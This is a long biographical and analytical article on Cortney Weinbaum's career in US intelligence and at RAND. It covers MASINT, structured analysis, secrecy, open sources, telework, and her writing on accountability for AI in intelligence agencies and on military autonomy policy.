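# Cortney Weinbaum's career in US intelligence and at RAND

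## Physics degree and early career as an intelligence officer

Cortney Weinbaum is a senior management scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, where she specialises in intelligence and space. She began her career developing sensors at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the US Department of Defense. She then consulted for defence and intelligence agencies for about ten years before joining RAND.

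### From Michigan to the DIA

Weinbaum earned a bachelor's degree in physics at the University of Michigan. The fullest account of how she went from there into intelligence is *Cortney Weinbaum* (2018), a short alumni article by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in a magazine for physics students. She loved physics but had no settled career in mind. She was in her third year at the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and she immediately applied for a summer internship at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The internship led to a full-time post when she graduated in 2003.

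At the agency she designed new systems for collecting intelligence, focusing on radio-frequency and electromagnetic systems. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018), a RAND paper, lists her job there as project manager for collection systems in measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT), which identifies objects or events from physical traces such as electromagnetic emissions. It is hard to tell from these two descriptions whether she mainly did the engineering or mainly ran the projects, and neither includes the name of a system she worked on.

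The DIA is one of 18 organisations in the US intelligence community (IC), the government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. Two, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, are independent, and the other 16 belong to six government departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004, is the president's principal adviser on intelligence and, according to the Congressional Research Service, works with a defence under secretary to coordinate collection, analysis and dissemination across the community.

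Those three words describe how information gets from a sensor to a decision-maker. Suppose a defence official wants to know whether a foreign army is readying its air defences for war. Managers turn the question into tasks for particular sensors and human sources. The sensors collect data, and specialists process the raw recordings into something a reader can use. Analysts then weigh that material against every other kind of intelligence the government holds, a step called all-source analysis, and send the official a written assessment. Some of these reports are daily briefings for the secretary of defence or the secretary of state. Others are National Intelligence Estimates, which the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics* describes as often taking a longer view and drawing on the whole intelligence community.

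Weinbaum and her RAND co-authors wrote in 2018 that even the best analysis has no value if a policymaker does not get it in time to act. They quoted Jack Davis, a former CIA analyst, on the dilemma this creates when warning of an attack: analysts who wait for hard evidence usually warn too late, but they may not persuade anybody without it.

### How MASINT differs from signals intelligence

Weinbaum's first job was in intelligence collection, in measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT), a discipline that even specialists have found awkward to define. The better-known signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the National Security Agency as responsible for SIGINT. An earlier version of the guide, *What is Intelligence*, defined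 MASINT by exclusion, as technically derived data "other than imagery and SIGINT". The office has since rewritten the entry to start from a method, quantitative analysis.

An air-defence radar illustrates the distinction. Suppose it sends out 1,000 pulses a second. A distant SIGINT receiver picks up the pulses and measures the gap between them, which is one thousandth of a second. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres in that time. An echo has to return before the next pulse leaves, or the radar may confuse it with another echo, so this radar can measure distances without ambiguity only up to about 150 kilometres. With the frequency and a few other measurements, an analyst can judge what type of radar it is and what it is for. The analyst gets all of this from a signal that the crew meant to transmit.

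Now the crew switches the transmitter off. The SIGINT receiver picks up nothing, but the radar's diesel generator is still running, and its windings and cables unintentionally emit a weak electromagnetic field. The field repeats at the frequency of the generator's current, with small irregularities that depend on the machine's design and wear. A MASINT sensor records the pattern, and an analyst compares it with a library of known patterns. If it matches, the analyst can say that this kind of generator, perhaps this particular one, is still running on the hill.

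Close to its source, a leaked low-frequency field of this kind weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor twice as far away receives about an eighth of the strength. The designer has to get the sensor close, make it extremely sensitive, or find a way to separate the pattern from background noise. This physical limit helps explain why an agency would want a physicist for the job.

The line between SIGINT and MASINT is less clear in practice than in the example. A SIGINT receiver may find a radar and so help operators aim a MASINT sensor, and specialists in both fields may be interested in the fine details of a deliberate pulse. Weinbaum's systems were for radio-frequency and electromagnetic measurement, the part of MASINT closest to SIGINT. Her published biographies do not describe what the systems measured.

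### Consulting and structured analytic techniques

After the DIA she moved away from physics. According to the alumni article, she spent ten years consulting for defence and intelligence agencies on strategic planning, operations and analytic tradecraft (the tools and methods that intelligence officers use). Her clients' names are not public.

Weinbaum's biographies repeatedly describe her leading multidisciplinary teams through structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that make an analyst's assumptions and reasoning visible so that others can test them. Weinbaum and her co-authors list a 2009 US government primer on these techniques in the references of their 2018 paper. *Cortney Weinbaum*, a profile from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a professional association, mentions this work without dating it, so she may have done some of it at RAND.

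The team can apply a widely used technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, to the silent radar. It lists every explanation it can think of, then the evidence, and then checks whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation.

| Evidence | The army moved the radar | The radar broke down | Commanders ordered silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pulses since Monday | Fits | Fits | Fits |
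| The generator is still running on the hill | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Two neighbouring radars stopped within the same hour | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

The fact in the top row started the inquiry, but it fits every explanation, so it doesn't help choose between them. Every explanation except an order to go silent conflicts with at least one of the other rows. That explanation is also the one that should worry the official who asked about preparations for war, because a radar that transmits nothing is harder to find and attack.

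An analyst working alone might well have reached the same answer by instinct, but the table lets a colleague who disagrees point to a particular cell. For example, the army may have driven the radar away and left the generator running as a decoy. In that case, the "Conflicts" in the first column is wrong and the team needs a photograph of the hill. The method cannot improve poor evidence, and the table will omit the true explanation if nobody on the team thinks of it. Someone who facilitates such a session, as Weinbaum did, runs the procedure and leaves most of the subject knowledge to the specialists in the room.

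### Two Meritorious Unit Citations

Before she joined RAND, Weinbaum led two teams that received the Director of National Intelligence's Meritorious Unit Citation. They received it for "advancing the IC's knowledge of two intractable intelligence topics", according to *Ms. Cortney Weinbaum*, a biography on the website of Meridian's diplomacy forum. Neither the biography nor the INSA profile names the topics.

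The citation honours a group rather than its leader. Under *DCID 7/1*, an older directive on intelligence awards, a unit could receive it for collective work "of a clearly superior nature" that significantly benefited the community's mission. *ICD 655*, which Mike McConnell issued as Director of National Intelligence in May 2007, normally allows a group only one award for a single accomplishment. If that rule applied to Weinbaum's teams, the two citations should be for separate pieces of work, which is consistent with the two topics in her biography.

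Intelligence agencies ordinarily don't disclose what an award was for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Intel*, a note on the 2007 directive, covert staff may not even take possession of their awards, which stay with the agency or the director's office. An outsider can therefore know that the two teams did well by the community's own standard, but cannot judge the work.

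### The move to RAND

Weinbaum explained her move to RAND only briefly to the physics magazine's readers. She had realised that she most enjoyed projects about the future, and a think tank offered more of them. No public source gives the date of the move. The earliest dated record of her at RAND is *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy*, a commentary of 13 October 2015 that she wrote with Richard Girven and Sina Beaghley for U.S. News & World Report. Her title at the time was project associate.

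Weinbaum started full-time at the DIA in 2003 and later consulted for ten years, so she is unlikely to have joined RAND before 2013. That leaves the period from 2013 to October 2015 for her move to RAND. Her full-time service at the DIA therefore lasted less than three years, unless "ten years" is rounded up or her jobs overlapped.

An award in the name of the Director of National Intelligence cannot predate the office, which was created in 2004. Weinbaum was a consultant by about 2006 at the latest, so she more likely received both citations during her consulting years. However, the older directive provided a separate medallion for contractors and consultants who did not qualify for other awards. As a consultant, she may still have led a team of government staff who did qualify, but no public source confirms this.

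Almost everything known about these years comes from Weinbaum herself. People in her position usually supply their own biographies, and hers show signs of this. The INSA and Meridian profiles share whole sentences, which also appear on an older alumni page, AIP's *Cortney Weinbaum*, where the job description is in the first person. Because the three profiles share a text, they count as one source.

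Her DIA service has somewhat better support. INSA's *Cortney Weinbaum* (2024), a notice for a podcast interview, describes her career as a journey from the DIA to RAND. Stronger evidence comes from the 2018 RAND paper, where she listed the DIA post and two of her co-authors, Girven and Richard Baffa, had worked at the agency. The citations have no similar outside support.

### What RAND is and who pays for its research

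RAND researches public policy for governments and other clients, and describes itself as nonpartisan. It does much of its defence work through federally funded research and development centres, which assist the US government but are not part of it. RAND runs four of these centres. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, sponsors three, and the Department of Homeland Security sponsors one.

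The National Defense Research Institute is the centre that matters most for Weinbaum's work. RAND's *About NSRD*, a page on its national security division, lists the institute's sponsors, which include the defence secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defence agencies and the defence intelligence community. The DIA, where Weinbaum started her career, belongs to that last group and so helps pay for the institute's research.

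Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a trade ranking of government contractors, puts RAND in 99th place with about $263 million in revenue, of which $171 million, or 65 per cent, came from defence. GovConWire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* reports a $452.5 million order for RAND's National Defense Research Institute, under a contract that could reach $985.6 million.

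You can often tell who paid for a study from its catalogue number. Weinbaum, Girven and Oberholtzer prepared *Millennial generation* (2016) for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and its number ends in OSD, as does the 2018 paper's. In 2017, Weinbaum and two colleagues wrote a guide for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps, and the guide's number ends in NGA.

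RAND also states that its publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors". This disclaimer appeared in the 2018 paper and again with RAND's tax return for the 2025 fiscal year. The conclusions are the researchers' own, and a sponsor does not endorse a study by paying for it. Criticism of an intelligence agency in a RAND report does not mean the agency admits the problem or that the government has adopted the report's recommendations.

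Despite the disclaimer, sponsors can influence what RAND studies, even when they do not influence the findings. RAND states openly that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its topics and questions. The 2018 paper was a partial exception. The researchers held a workshop with RAND colleagues in 2017 to ask which intelligence problems were going unaddressed, and they wrote that the Department of Defense had funded the work but the government had not directed it.

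## Secrecy and openly available information, 2015 to 2021

From 2015 to 2021, much of Weinbaum's published work, written with co-authors, examined how intelligence agencies should respond as secrets became harder to keep and more of the information they wanted became openly available.

### Fewer secrets, better protected

Weinbaum set out the problem in the October 2015 commentary on government secrecy, which she wrote with Girven and Beaghley. Girven had been director of analysis for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, and Beaghley had been a director for intelligence and information security on the National Security Council staff. The commentary is an opinion article with no new research and no named sponsor.

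Officials once typed secrets on paper, locked them in safes and counted the copies of the most sensitive ones. The RAND authors argued that three things had changed by 2015. A commercial satellite or a social media user might record an event before the government did, so classifying the information afterwards achieved little. One person could steal terabytes of data. The public trusted the agencies less and was demanding more openness.

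Their main remedy was to classify less, so that agencies could focus on protecting what matters most. They pointed out that agencies often give a finished report the same classification as its most secret source, even when readers could not identify the source and the conclusion matches public assessments. For example, an analyst might conclude from nine news reports and one intercepted phone call that a foreign port has closed. If the agency classifies the report at the level of the intercept, an official without the right clearance cannot read it, even though newspapers have reported the closure.

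They also wanted agencies to plan for leaks. Officials would work out what a leak would do to human sources, technical systems and relations with other countries, then decide whether the risk was worth taking.

Finally, they advised moving more information off classified systems, which cost more to run and attract thieves. Some offices already hid data in unlikely places on the internet, or published analysis without saying that it came from the government. The authors thought agencies could do this more widely. That advice is in tension with their call for more openness, since an agency that conceals its authorship may lose trust when people find out.

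The commentary contains no figures on how much information agencies classify needlessly, so readers have to rely on the authors' experience. A later RAND paper (2018) on whether the secrecy system is adequate also drew on expert opinion.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took a step in the same direction by writing down why it classifies information. US rules require officials to be able to explain a classification decision, but not to actually explain it. By June 2017, NGA had written explanations, with unclassified paraphrases, for 292 items in its classification guide, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Mark Bradley, who directed the government's classification oversight office, thought the paraphrases could reduce overclassification. No public evidence links NGA's decision to the commentary.

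### Signals intelligence outside government

Anyone could already buy satellite pictures, and Weinbaum next asked whether signals intelligence (SIGINT) was becoming available in a similar way. Many officials still regarded it as a job for governments alone. She wrote *SIGINT for Anyone* (2017) with Steven Berner, a RAND engineer with more than 40 years' experience of satellite and aerospace programmes, and Bruce McClintock, a retired Air Force brigadier general who had been the US defence attaché in Moscow. Judging by the paper's catalogue number, the client was the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

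The three authors scanned the market for examples, using only public material. They called the work exploratory, and it shows that certain capabilities exist but does not measure how many people use them.

They had planned to study commercialisation, meaning the capabilities that customers can buy on a legal market. They soon found that this left out too much. People could easily buy spyware that was illegal to use on an unwitting person in the United States, and hobbyists could build some equipment from cheap parts. They therefore chose the word democratisation, which covers anything that anyone can get, legally or illegally, whether they buy it, find it free or make it.

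Ship tracking was the most mature commercial use they found. Since 2002 international rules have required a growing number of ships to carry the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that helps prevent collisions by broadcasting a ship's identity and position. Receivers on shore originally collected these signals. From 2008 companies launched satellites that could pick up signals from ships in the open ocean, and sold the data.

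A captain who wants to hide can switch AIS off or broadcast a false position. Suppose a tanker switches AIS off but keeps its navigation radar running to avoid other ships. Three small commercial satellites pass overhead in formation and record the same radar pulse. The pulse reaches satellite A 100 microseconds before satellite B. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the tanker is about 30 kilometres closer to A than to B. The points on the sea that fit this difference form a curve. The arrival times at A and C give another curve, and the tanker is where the two cross. If they cross twice, a second measurement a little later usually shows which point is wrong.

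The satellite company's customer can then buy a photograph of the spot and compare the ship with past AIS records. The customer has used only what SIGINT specialists call the signal's "externals", such as its strength and frequency. Nobody has broken a code or read the signal's content, which the specialists call its "internals".

In 2017 an American start-up, HawkEye 360, planned to launch three trial satellites to locate radio signals. Weinbaum and her co-authors wrote that success would give companies and foreign governments an unprecedented service. The satellites went into orbit in December 2018.

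Other capabilities in the paper were cheaper, and some were plainly criminal in the wrong hands.

| Capability | Reported price | Who used, built or sold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that captured unencrypted video from US drones | $26 | Insurgents in Iraq, in 2009 |
| Spyware for phones and computers | About $50 to $200 for a monthly or annual subscription | Tens of thousands of private customers |
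| A small system for bulk internet surveillance | Under $900 | Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, who built it in a week |
| A device that sends false data to a Globalstar satellite | $1,000 | A security researcher, in 2015 |
| A tool for eavesdropping on a target's computer or phone | $200,000 a year | Hacking Team, whose reported clients included several governments |

The word "anyone" does not fit the bottom row well. A government can pay $200,000 a year for spyware it might once have had to build, but a private citizen is unlikely to do the same. The paper also covers the jamming and hijacking of satellites, which the US government may class as electronic warfare or cyber operations. It includes them because people outside government care about the result, not which agency has the legal authority.

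Weinbaum and colleagues found nothing that could replace the government's own systems. They thought commercial data would be most useful for helping analysts decide where to point those systems, and for sharing with foreign partners who cannot see classified material. They left the hardest policy questions open, including how the limits on US agencies monitoring Americans would apply to signals data collected by a private company.

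Later events support the general claim. In 2021 the American company Recorded Future discovered that Chinese spies were communicating with malware inside India's power grid, according to *How private intelligence companies became the new spymasters* (Engelsberg Ideas). The National Intelligence University (2023) described a "democratization of intelligence" in Ukraine, where phones and other recording devices had made every individual a potential source.

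### Which work can leave secure buildings

Analysts who can do useful work with public data may not need a secure building. Most intelligence officers work in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building designed to protect highly classified information. NGA had a practical reason to look for alternatives. Some of its staff used unclassified satellite images to make unclassified products for people without access to secure networks. But the agency's email, personnel and timekeeping systems were on classified networks, so these employees still needed a SCIF for tasks such as filling in a timesheet.

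NGA's Human Development Directorate sponsored a project that produced two RAND reports in April 2018. For *Understanding Government Telework*, Weinbaum, Triezenberg and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and examined seven federal agencies, including NASA, the Internal Revenue Service and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Graduate students at Syracuse University conducted interviews under Robert Murrett, a retired vice admiral and former NGA director. In *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan, Karlyn Stanley and Abby Schendt applied the findings to intelligence agencies and added interviews inside NGA.

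The seven agencies are a limited guide, since none is an intelligence agency. The researchers chose them partly because they already had telework programmes, so the sample can show what working programmes have in common but not how often such programmes fail.

Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues found no law against doing unclassified intelligence work outside a SCIF. They did not draw up one list of jobs to move, because the answer differs between agencies. NGA's work with unclassified imagery was an obvious candidate. They identified three legal instruments that matter most:

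- The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 makes agencies responsible for protecting their information and computer systems, which includes systems that staff reach from elsewhere.
- The Telework Enhancement Act of 2010 defines telework and requires agencies to decide which employees are eligible.
- Executive Order 13556 sets up common rules for "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but still needs protection.

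They found no specific law on personal phones and laptops, so each agency has to write its own policy.

Moving work out of a SCIF may not save money. An agency may spend less on security clearances and utilities and lose fewer employees, but it has to pay for remote log-on, collaboration tools and ways to transfer files between systems. Because the net savings are uncertain, the authors suggested that agencies decide on other grounds, such as whether work could continue in an emergency.

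The paper's most direct security concern was a data spill, in which someone puts classified information on an unclassified system. An analyst who knows both the public and the secret facts about a missile base could cause one with a single careless sentence. The paper recommended clear guides on what staff may handle outside secure facilities. Agencies also have to defend remote systems against hackers and watch for employees who might steal information, which is harder when employees work off-site.

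A guide cannot remove every risk. As an opinion article in The Hill pointed out, how an agency uses data can be extremely sensitive even when the data are not. If a foreign service sees an analyst download 40 public photographs of one bridge, it learns that the United States is interested in that bridge.

Recruitment was part of the case for change. *The Millennial Generation*, Weinbaum's 2016 report with Girven and Oberholtzer, argued that agencies had to engage people born between about 1980 and 2004 as intelligence officers, clients, partners and members of the public, and identified areas for further study. In the telework report, Weinbaum and colleagues cited this work and added that some millennials would turn down or leave a job that lacked flexible hours and locations, even if doing so cost them pay.

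The pandemic tested the idea two years later. Telework had been uncommon in the intelligence community, but Federal News Network reported that Bill Evanina, then the government's top counterintelligence official, said in 2020 that people working at home had been just as successful, with some exceptions. NGA rebuilt its unclassified systems. Its director, Robert Sharp, told an industry audience that staff could start products at an unclassified level and finish them in a secure building, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Utilizing Unclassified Data*. They could do some tasks remotely, such as preparing data for machine learning.

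In January 2025 the Department of Defense, which includes NGA, ordered all its employees back to in-person work. By July about 62,000 of its 780,000 employees, or 8 per cent, had exceptions, according to *Civilian Telework and Remote Work*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO also told the department to evaluate its telework programmes against its own goals, much as Weinbaum and her co-authors had recommended in 2018.

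An analyst can also work far from colleagues without leaving a secure facility. *The Solitary Intelligence Officer* (Mohr, 2025) describes three years of working this way in Colorado for a team in Washington. This arrangement helps an agency hire people who do not want to move, but it does not reduce the amount of work on classified systems.

### Five proposals for intelligence leaders

In September 2018 Weinbaum, John Parachini, Girven, Michael Decker and Richard Baffa addressed the intelligence community as a whole in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*. They drew on existing research and their own experience, and each of the five main chapters contains a proposal. The contents page lists no separate authors for the chapters, so no particular chapter can safely be credited to her.

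The authors recommended that the intelligence community give more priority to strategic warning of major events and develop new methods for it. From 1979 to 2011, the community had a national officer for warning. It then made warning every analyst's job, and critics objected that nobody would be accountable for a failure. The authors saw reasonable arguments for both arrangements but thought methods mattered more. Traditional warning relies on lists of signs, such as troops leaving barracks, but an analyst can only write such a list for an event somebody has already imagined.

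An analyst may spend days on a question that another agency answered months ago, because agencies have no shared record of the answer. Weinbaum and colleagues proposed connecting the systems that agencies use to assign, collect, process and distribute intelligence, and managing them centrally while agencies still do the work. They suggested that an office under the Director of National Intelligence might need access to every source.

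After the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden and two shootings at military sites, agencies gave many counterintelligence officers the extra job of watching for dangerous insiders, often without more resources. The paper recommended that separate senior officials manage security, at least in the larger departments, so that counterintelligence officers could concentrate on catching spies and terrorists.

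**Publicly available information.** Analysts should use open sources in all their work, and agencies should set standards for judging whether those sources are reliable.

Agencies should organise themselves so they can move analysts and collection systems to a new problem before it becomes an emergency.

The authors believed the proposals would work best together. For example, better use of public information could give agencies earlier warning, and so more time to move people. The unified system is harder to reconcile with the rest of Weinbaum's work. It would let more analysts find more secrets, but the 2015 commentary had warned how much one thief could take. The 2018 paper proposed limiting access to people with the right clearance and a need to know, but Snowden had a clearance too. An office with access to everything would also be an exceptionally valuable target.

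### The argument over open sources

Weinbaum also put open sources first in a 2018 article with John Shanahan, an Air Force general. She returned to the subject in April 2021, alone and in much stronger language, in a commentary for Defense One, a defence news site. *The Intelligence Community's Deadly Bias Toward Classified Sources* argued that agencies preferred billion-dollar secret satellites to free information on the internet, and that this preference was causing deaths.

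She gave three main examples. Russia had used social media in public view to influence elections in several countries, and US politicians said they had not received adequate warning. Government advisers wanted Congress to create a centre to translate important Chinese documents, although the government already had an open-source centre, which had closed its website. And the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had announced their intentions publicly.

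She blamed the way agencies divided the work. Few intelligence officers had open-source duties in their ordinary jobs, and successive administrations had allowed the decline of the Open Source Enterprise, the office that should have led the work.

The examples show that public evidence existed, but not that bias was the only reason agencies failed to act on it. Important posts are much easier to pick out after an attack than among millions of others beforehand. The Capitol case also involves the legal limits on monitoring Americans that Weinbaum and her co-authors had raised in 2017. A foreign intelligence agency may ignore a domestic post because of those limits, even if its analysts value public information.

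Her claim that some officers looked only at classified sources also needs qualifying. In 2018 she and her co-authors had written that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both had groups that analysed social media and rated its credibility. They thought agencies were less sure how to handle data from unclassified sensors. More broadly, they criticised the intelligence community for treating open sources as a separate speciality, when every analyst should be using them. This supports her point about how agencies divide the work more than it supports a claim that they overlooked open sources.

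Weinbaum and her co-authors acknowledged in 2018 that much public information is inaccurate or unreliable. A false AIS signal can show a ship hundreds of kilometres from its real position, and anyone who relies only on public tracking data will believe it. Policymakers can read the same posts as analysts, often sooner, so analysts add most by checking public claims against other evidence, including secret evidence, which takes time. Weinbaum's argument is a stronger case for starting with open sources and checking them than for relying on them.

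The intelligence community's stated plans have since moved towards her position. In March 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA published a joint open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026. Its goals were to share the data that agencies buy, coordinate collection, adopt new tools, and develop the open-source workforce and its tradecraft. The last is close to what the 2018 paper called for.

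Some critics wanted a bigger change. In *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances*, a contributor to The Cipher Brief proposed a new agency whose analysis would be unclassified from the start, so that officials could read it on their phones and share it with allies. The contributor cited the maps of Russian forces that the United States declassified before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and asked whether they had needed to be secret. The 2024 strategy kept open-source work within the existing agencies.

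That strategy is nearing its end. It set goals for the community, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often analysts now use public information in their routine reports, the subject of Weinbaum's complaint in 2021.

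## Artificial intelligence and research ethics, 2016 to 2019

While Weinbaum was writing about secrecy and open sources, she also wrote about the software that intelligence agencies use to process what they collect. Between 2016 and 2019 she published an essay on who should be accountable for that software, an article with an Air Force general on how to use more of it, and a RAND report on the ethics of scientific research.

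### Who answers for an algorithm

Weinbaum published the opinion essay *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Agencies* in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, on 18 July 2016. Its premise is that agencies developing new algorithms had nobody responsible for anticipating how they might go wrong, no guidelines for deciding when a risk was too great, and nobody with the authority to decide that a system should not be built.

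She explained the danger with a stock-trading trick. A computer program places hundreds or thousands of orders to buy a stock. Rival programs detect the demand and raise their prices. The first program sells its own shares at the higher price and cancels its orders, which its designers never intended to complete. If it holds 10,000 shares and pushes the price from $20.00 to $20.05, it makes $500 in less than a second. The trick works because the designers know how their rivals' software interprets market activity.

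To show how common this was, Weinbaum cited a figure from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that traders cancel 96 to 97 per cent of stock orders before they are filled. This is weak evidence of manipulation, since honest traders also cancel orders constantly as prices move. But her argument depends only on the possibility that an opponent could learn how a system makes decisions.

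She then imagined software that took in enemy communications in every language, reports from human spies and data from every sensor, and combined them into one assessment. In her scenario, the United States is negotiating a nuclear treaty with a hostile regime that has found a way to manipulate the software's inputs. The regime might settle for 2,000 uranium centrifuges, but it plants messages suggesting that it will walk out if offered fewer than 5,000. American diplomats arrive overestimating its minimum demands, so the regime has largely determined the result before the talks begin.

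Governments planted false messages long before they had computers. But when analysts share one system, an enemy who understands it has to fool only that system, rather than a dozen people who think differently. Weinbaum also described a cruder attack, in which a foreign state breaks in and replaces the system's code so that it no longer produces accurate intelligence about that state.

Her hardest case involves no enemy interference. A human analyst disagrees with a computer's warning of an imminent attack, and the CIA must decide whether to warn the president. Weinbaum asked how to weigh the two assessments but left the question open.

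It is difficult because major attacks are rare. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 1,000, and the machine raises an alarm for 90 per cent of attacks and on 1 per cent of quiet days. Over 1,000 days it would average about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. An analyst who dismissed every alarm would be right about 11 times out of 12 but would miss every attack. In practice, nobody would know these percentages, because there are too few major attacks to test the machine against.

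Weinbaum proposed that the intelligence community (IC) develop standards for assessing AI risks, make somebody responsible for the assessments, and give somebody authority to oversee the programmes. These measures would establish who is accountable for the warning system, but not when to believe its warnings. They are also in tension with her claim that such a system is valuable because it allows an immediate response. Human checks take time, so an analyst's right to object becomes less useful the faster the response has to be.

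### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Weinbaum described the Department of Defense as further ahead than the intelligence community (IC). She said its directive on autonomy in weapon systems required a human interface and allowed an operator to intervene at any time, while the IC had no such directive.

She was right about the IC, but she made the Pentagon's rule sound stricter than it was. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons that an operator can supervise and override were only one type of autonomous weapon, so not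 all of them had to let an operator intervene at any time.

The directive required controls that trained operators could understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also aimed to prevent what it called unintended engagements, meaning damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The department reissued the directive in 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, told reporters that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

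An intelligence directive on the same model would therefore have left a good deal to the judgement of whoever applied it.

### Rules for AI in the intelligence community

The US intelligence community published its first common guidance on AI ethics in two documents on 23 July 2020, as C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) reported. The *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* contain six commitments, covering law and integrity, transparency and accountability, objectivity, human judgement, security, and scientific rigour. They state general norms and do not override laws or existing policies.

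The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) is more practical. It consists mostly of questions for the people who buy, build or use an AI system, such as who the "accountable human" is and whether that person knows it, what harm a false alarm could do, and whether whoever receives complaints has authority to limit or stop the system. Weinbaum had complained that nobody was asking such questions. The framework is meant for every project team, but it is "not a checklist" and sets no level of risk at which a team must stop. On her hardest case, it includes a question about whom to involve in unresolved disputes over an AI's outputs, which leaves the matter roughly where she had left it.

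Binding rules took much longer. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was still drafting its first directive on AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). ODNI signed *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 January 2025, eight and a half years after Weinbaum's essay. Congress has also written some duties into law in *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a section of the US Code it amended in December 2025.

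| What Weinbaum asked for in 2016 | The 2020 framework | The 2025 directive and the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards for assessing risk | Questions about goals, harms and testing | Impact assessments, and testing standards in proportion to risk |
| Somebody responsible for the assessment | An "accountable human" for each system | A chief AI officer in every agency |
| Authority over programmes | A question about who can limit or stop a system | Chief AI officers oversee each system until its removal, but agencies can waive minimum safeguards |

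The directive goes further than the framework on disagreements between people and machines. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings "when appropriate". Under this rule, the analyst in Weinbaum's example may overrule the computer. The directive doesn't explain how to decide when to do so, and it may not be possible to write a general rule for this.

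On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy, and its associated guidance. ODNI had based the directive's impact assessments and risk framework on that policy. The directive rests on statutes and an older executive order, so the new memorandum does not obviously cancel it, but some of the directive's provisions now refer to withdrawn documents. The White House ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems, an update of the autonomous weapons directive and a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the weapons update as pending that summer.

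The 2020 principles have a stronger legal basis. A statute requires ODNI's AI policies to be consistent with them or any successor guidance, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. ODNI could still replace the principles with weaker ones.

Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens or tightens controls on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution after a period of relatively few restrictions on technology firms. The text gives some support to both views. It orders agencies to adopt advanced commercial models "without delay", but also bars unlawful surveillance and holds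 agency heads accountable for civil liberties.

### Too much data for analysts

Weinbaum's next publication on AI put more weight on its benefits. Her co-author, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, led Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to video from drones. Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018) argued in *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, an article in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, that agencies were collecting far more data than their analysts could use. They drew on their own experience and published sources.

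Maven was meant to reduce the time analysts spent watching drone video. For example, if 100 drones each film for 20 hours a day, they produce 2,000 hours of video, which takes 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts to watch. If software picks out the 2 per cent that shows vehicles or people, five analysts can watch the remaining 40 hours. The other 245 can do other work, but if the software misses a truck under a camouflage net, nobody is likely to see it.

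Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, had asked the Maven team to find software that would "augment, amplify, and automate" the analysis of such video. Weinbaum and Shanahan saw drone footage as one example of a general failure, in which data sat in too many formats and in systems that did not connect. The Pentagon intended to field thousands of unmanned aircraft, ships and vehicles without a clear plan for analysing what they recorded. Analysts could have too much data to search while still having access to too little.

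Weinbaum and Shanahan wanted machines to sort the data, find patterns and raise alerts so that people could spend the time saved on creative thinking and the hardest problems. They borrowed a model from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who had described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Machine learning would mainly shorten the first two steps. But they also considered letting machines act before an operator had time to read the alert, within limits that people had approved in advance. Weinbaum had worried about that kind of speed in 2016, but here she and Shanahan treated it partly as an advantage that rivals might seize first. They ended by asking, without answering, whether countries would slow their machines to the speed of human thought.

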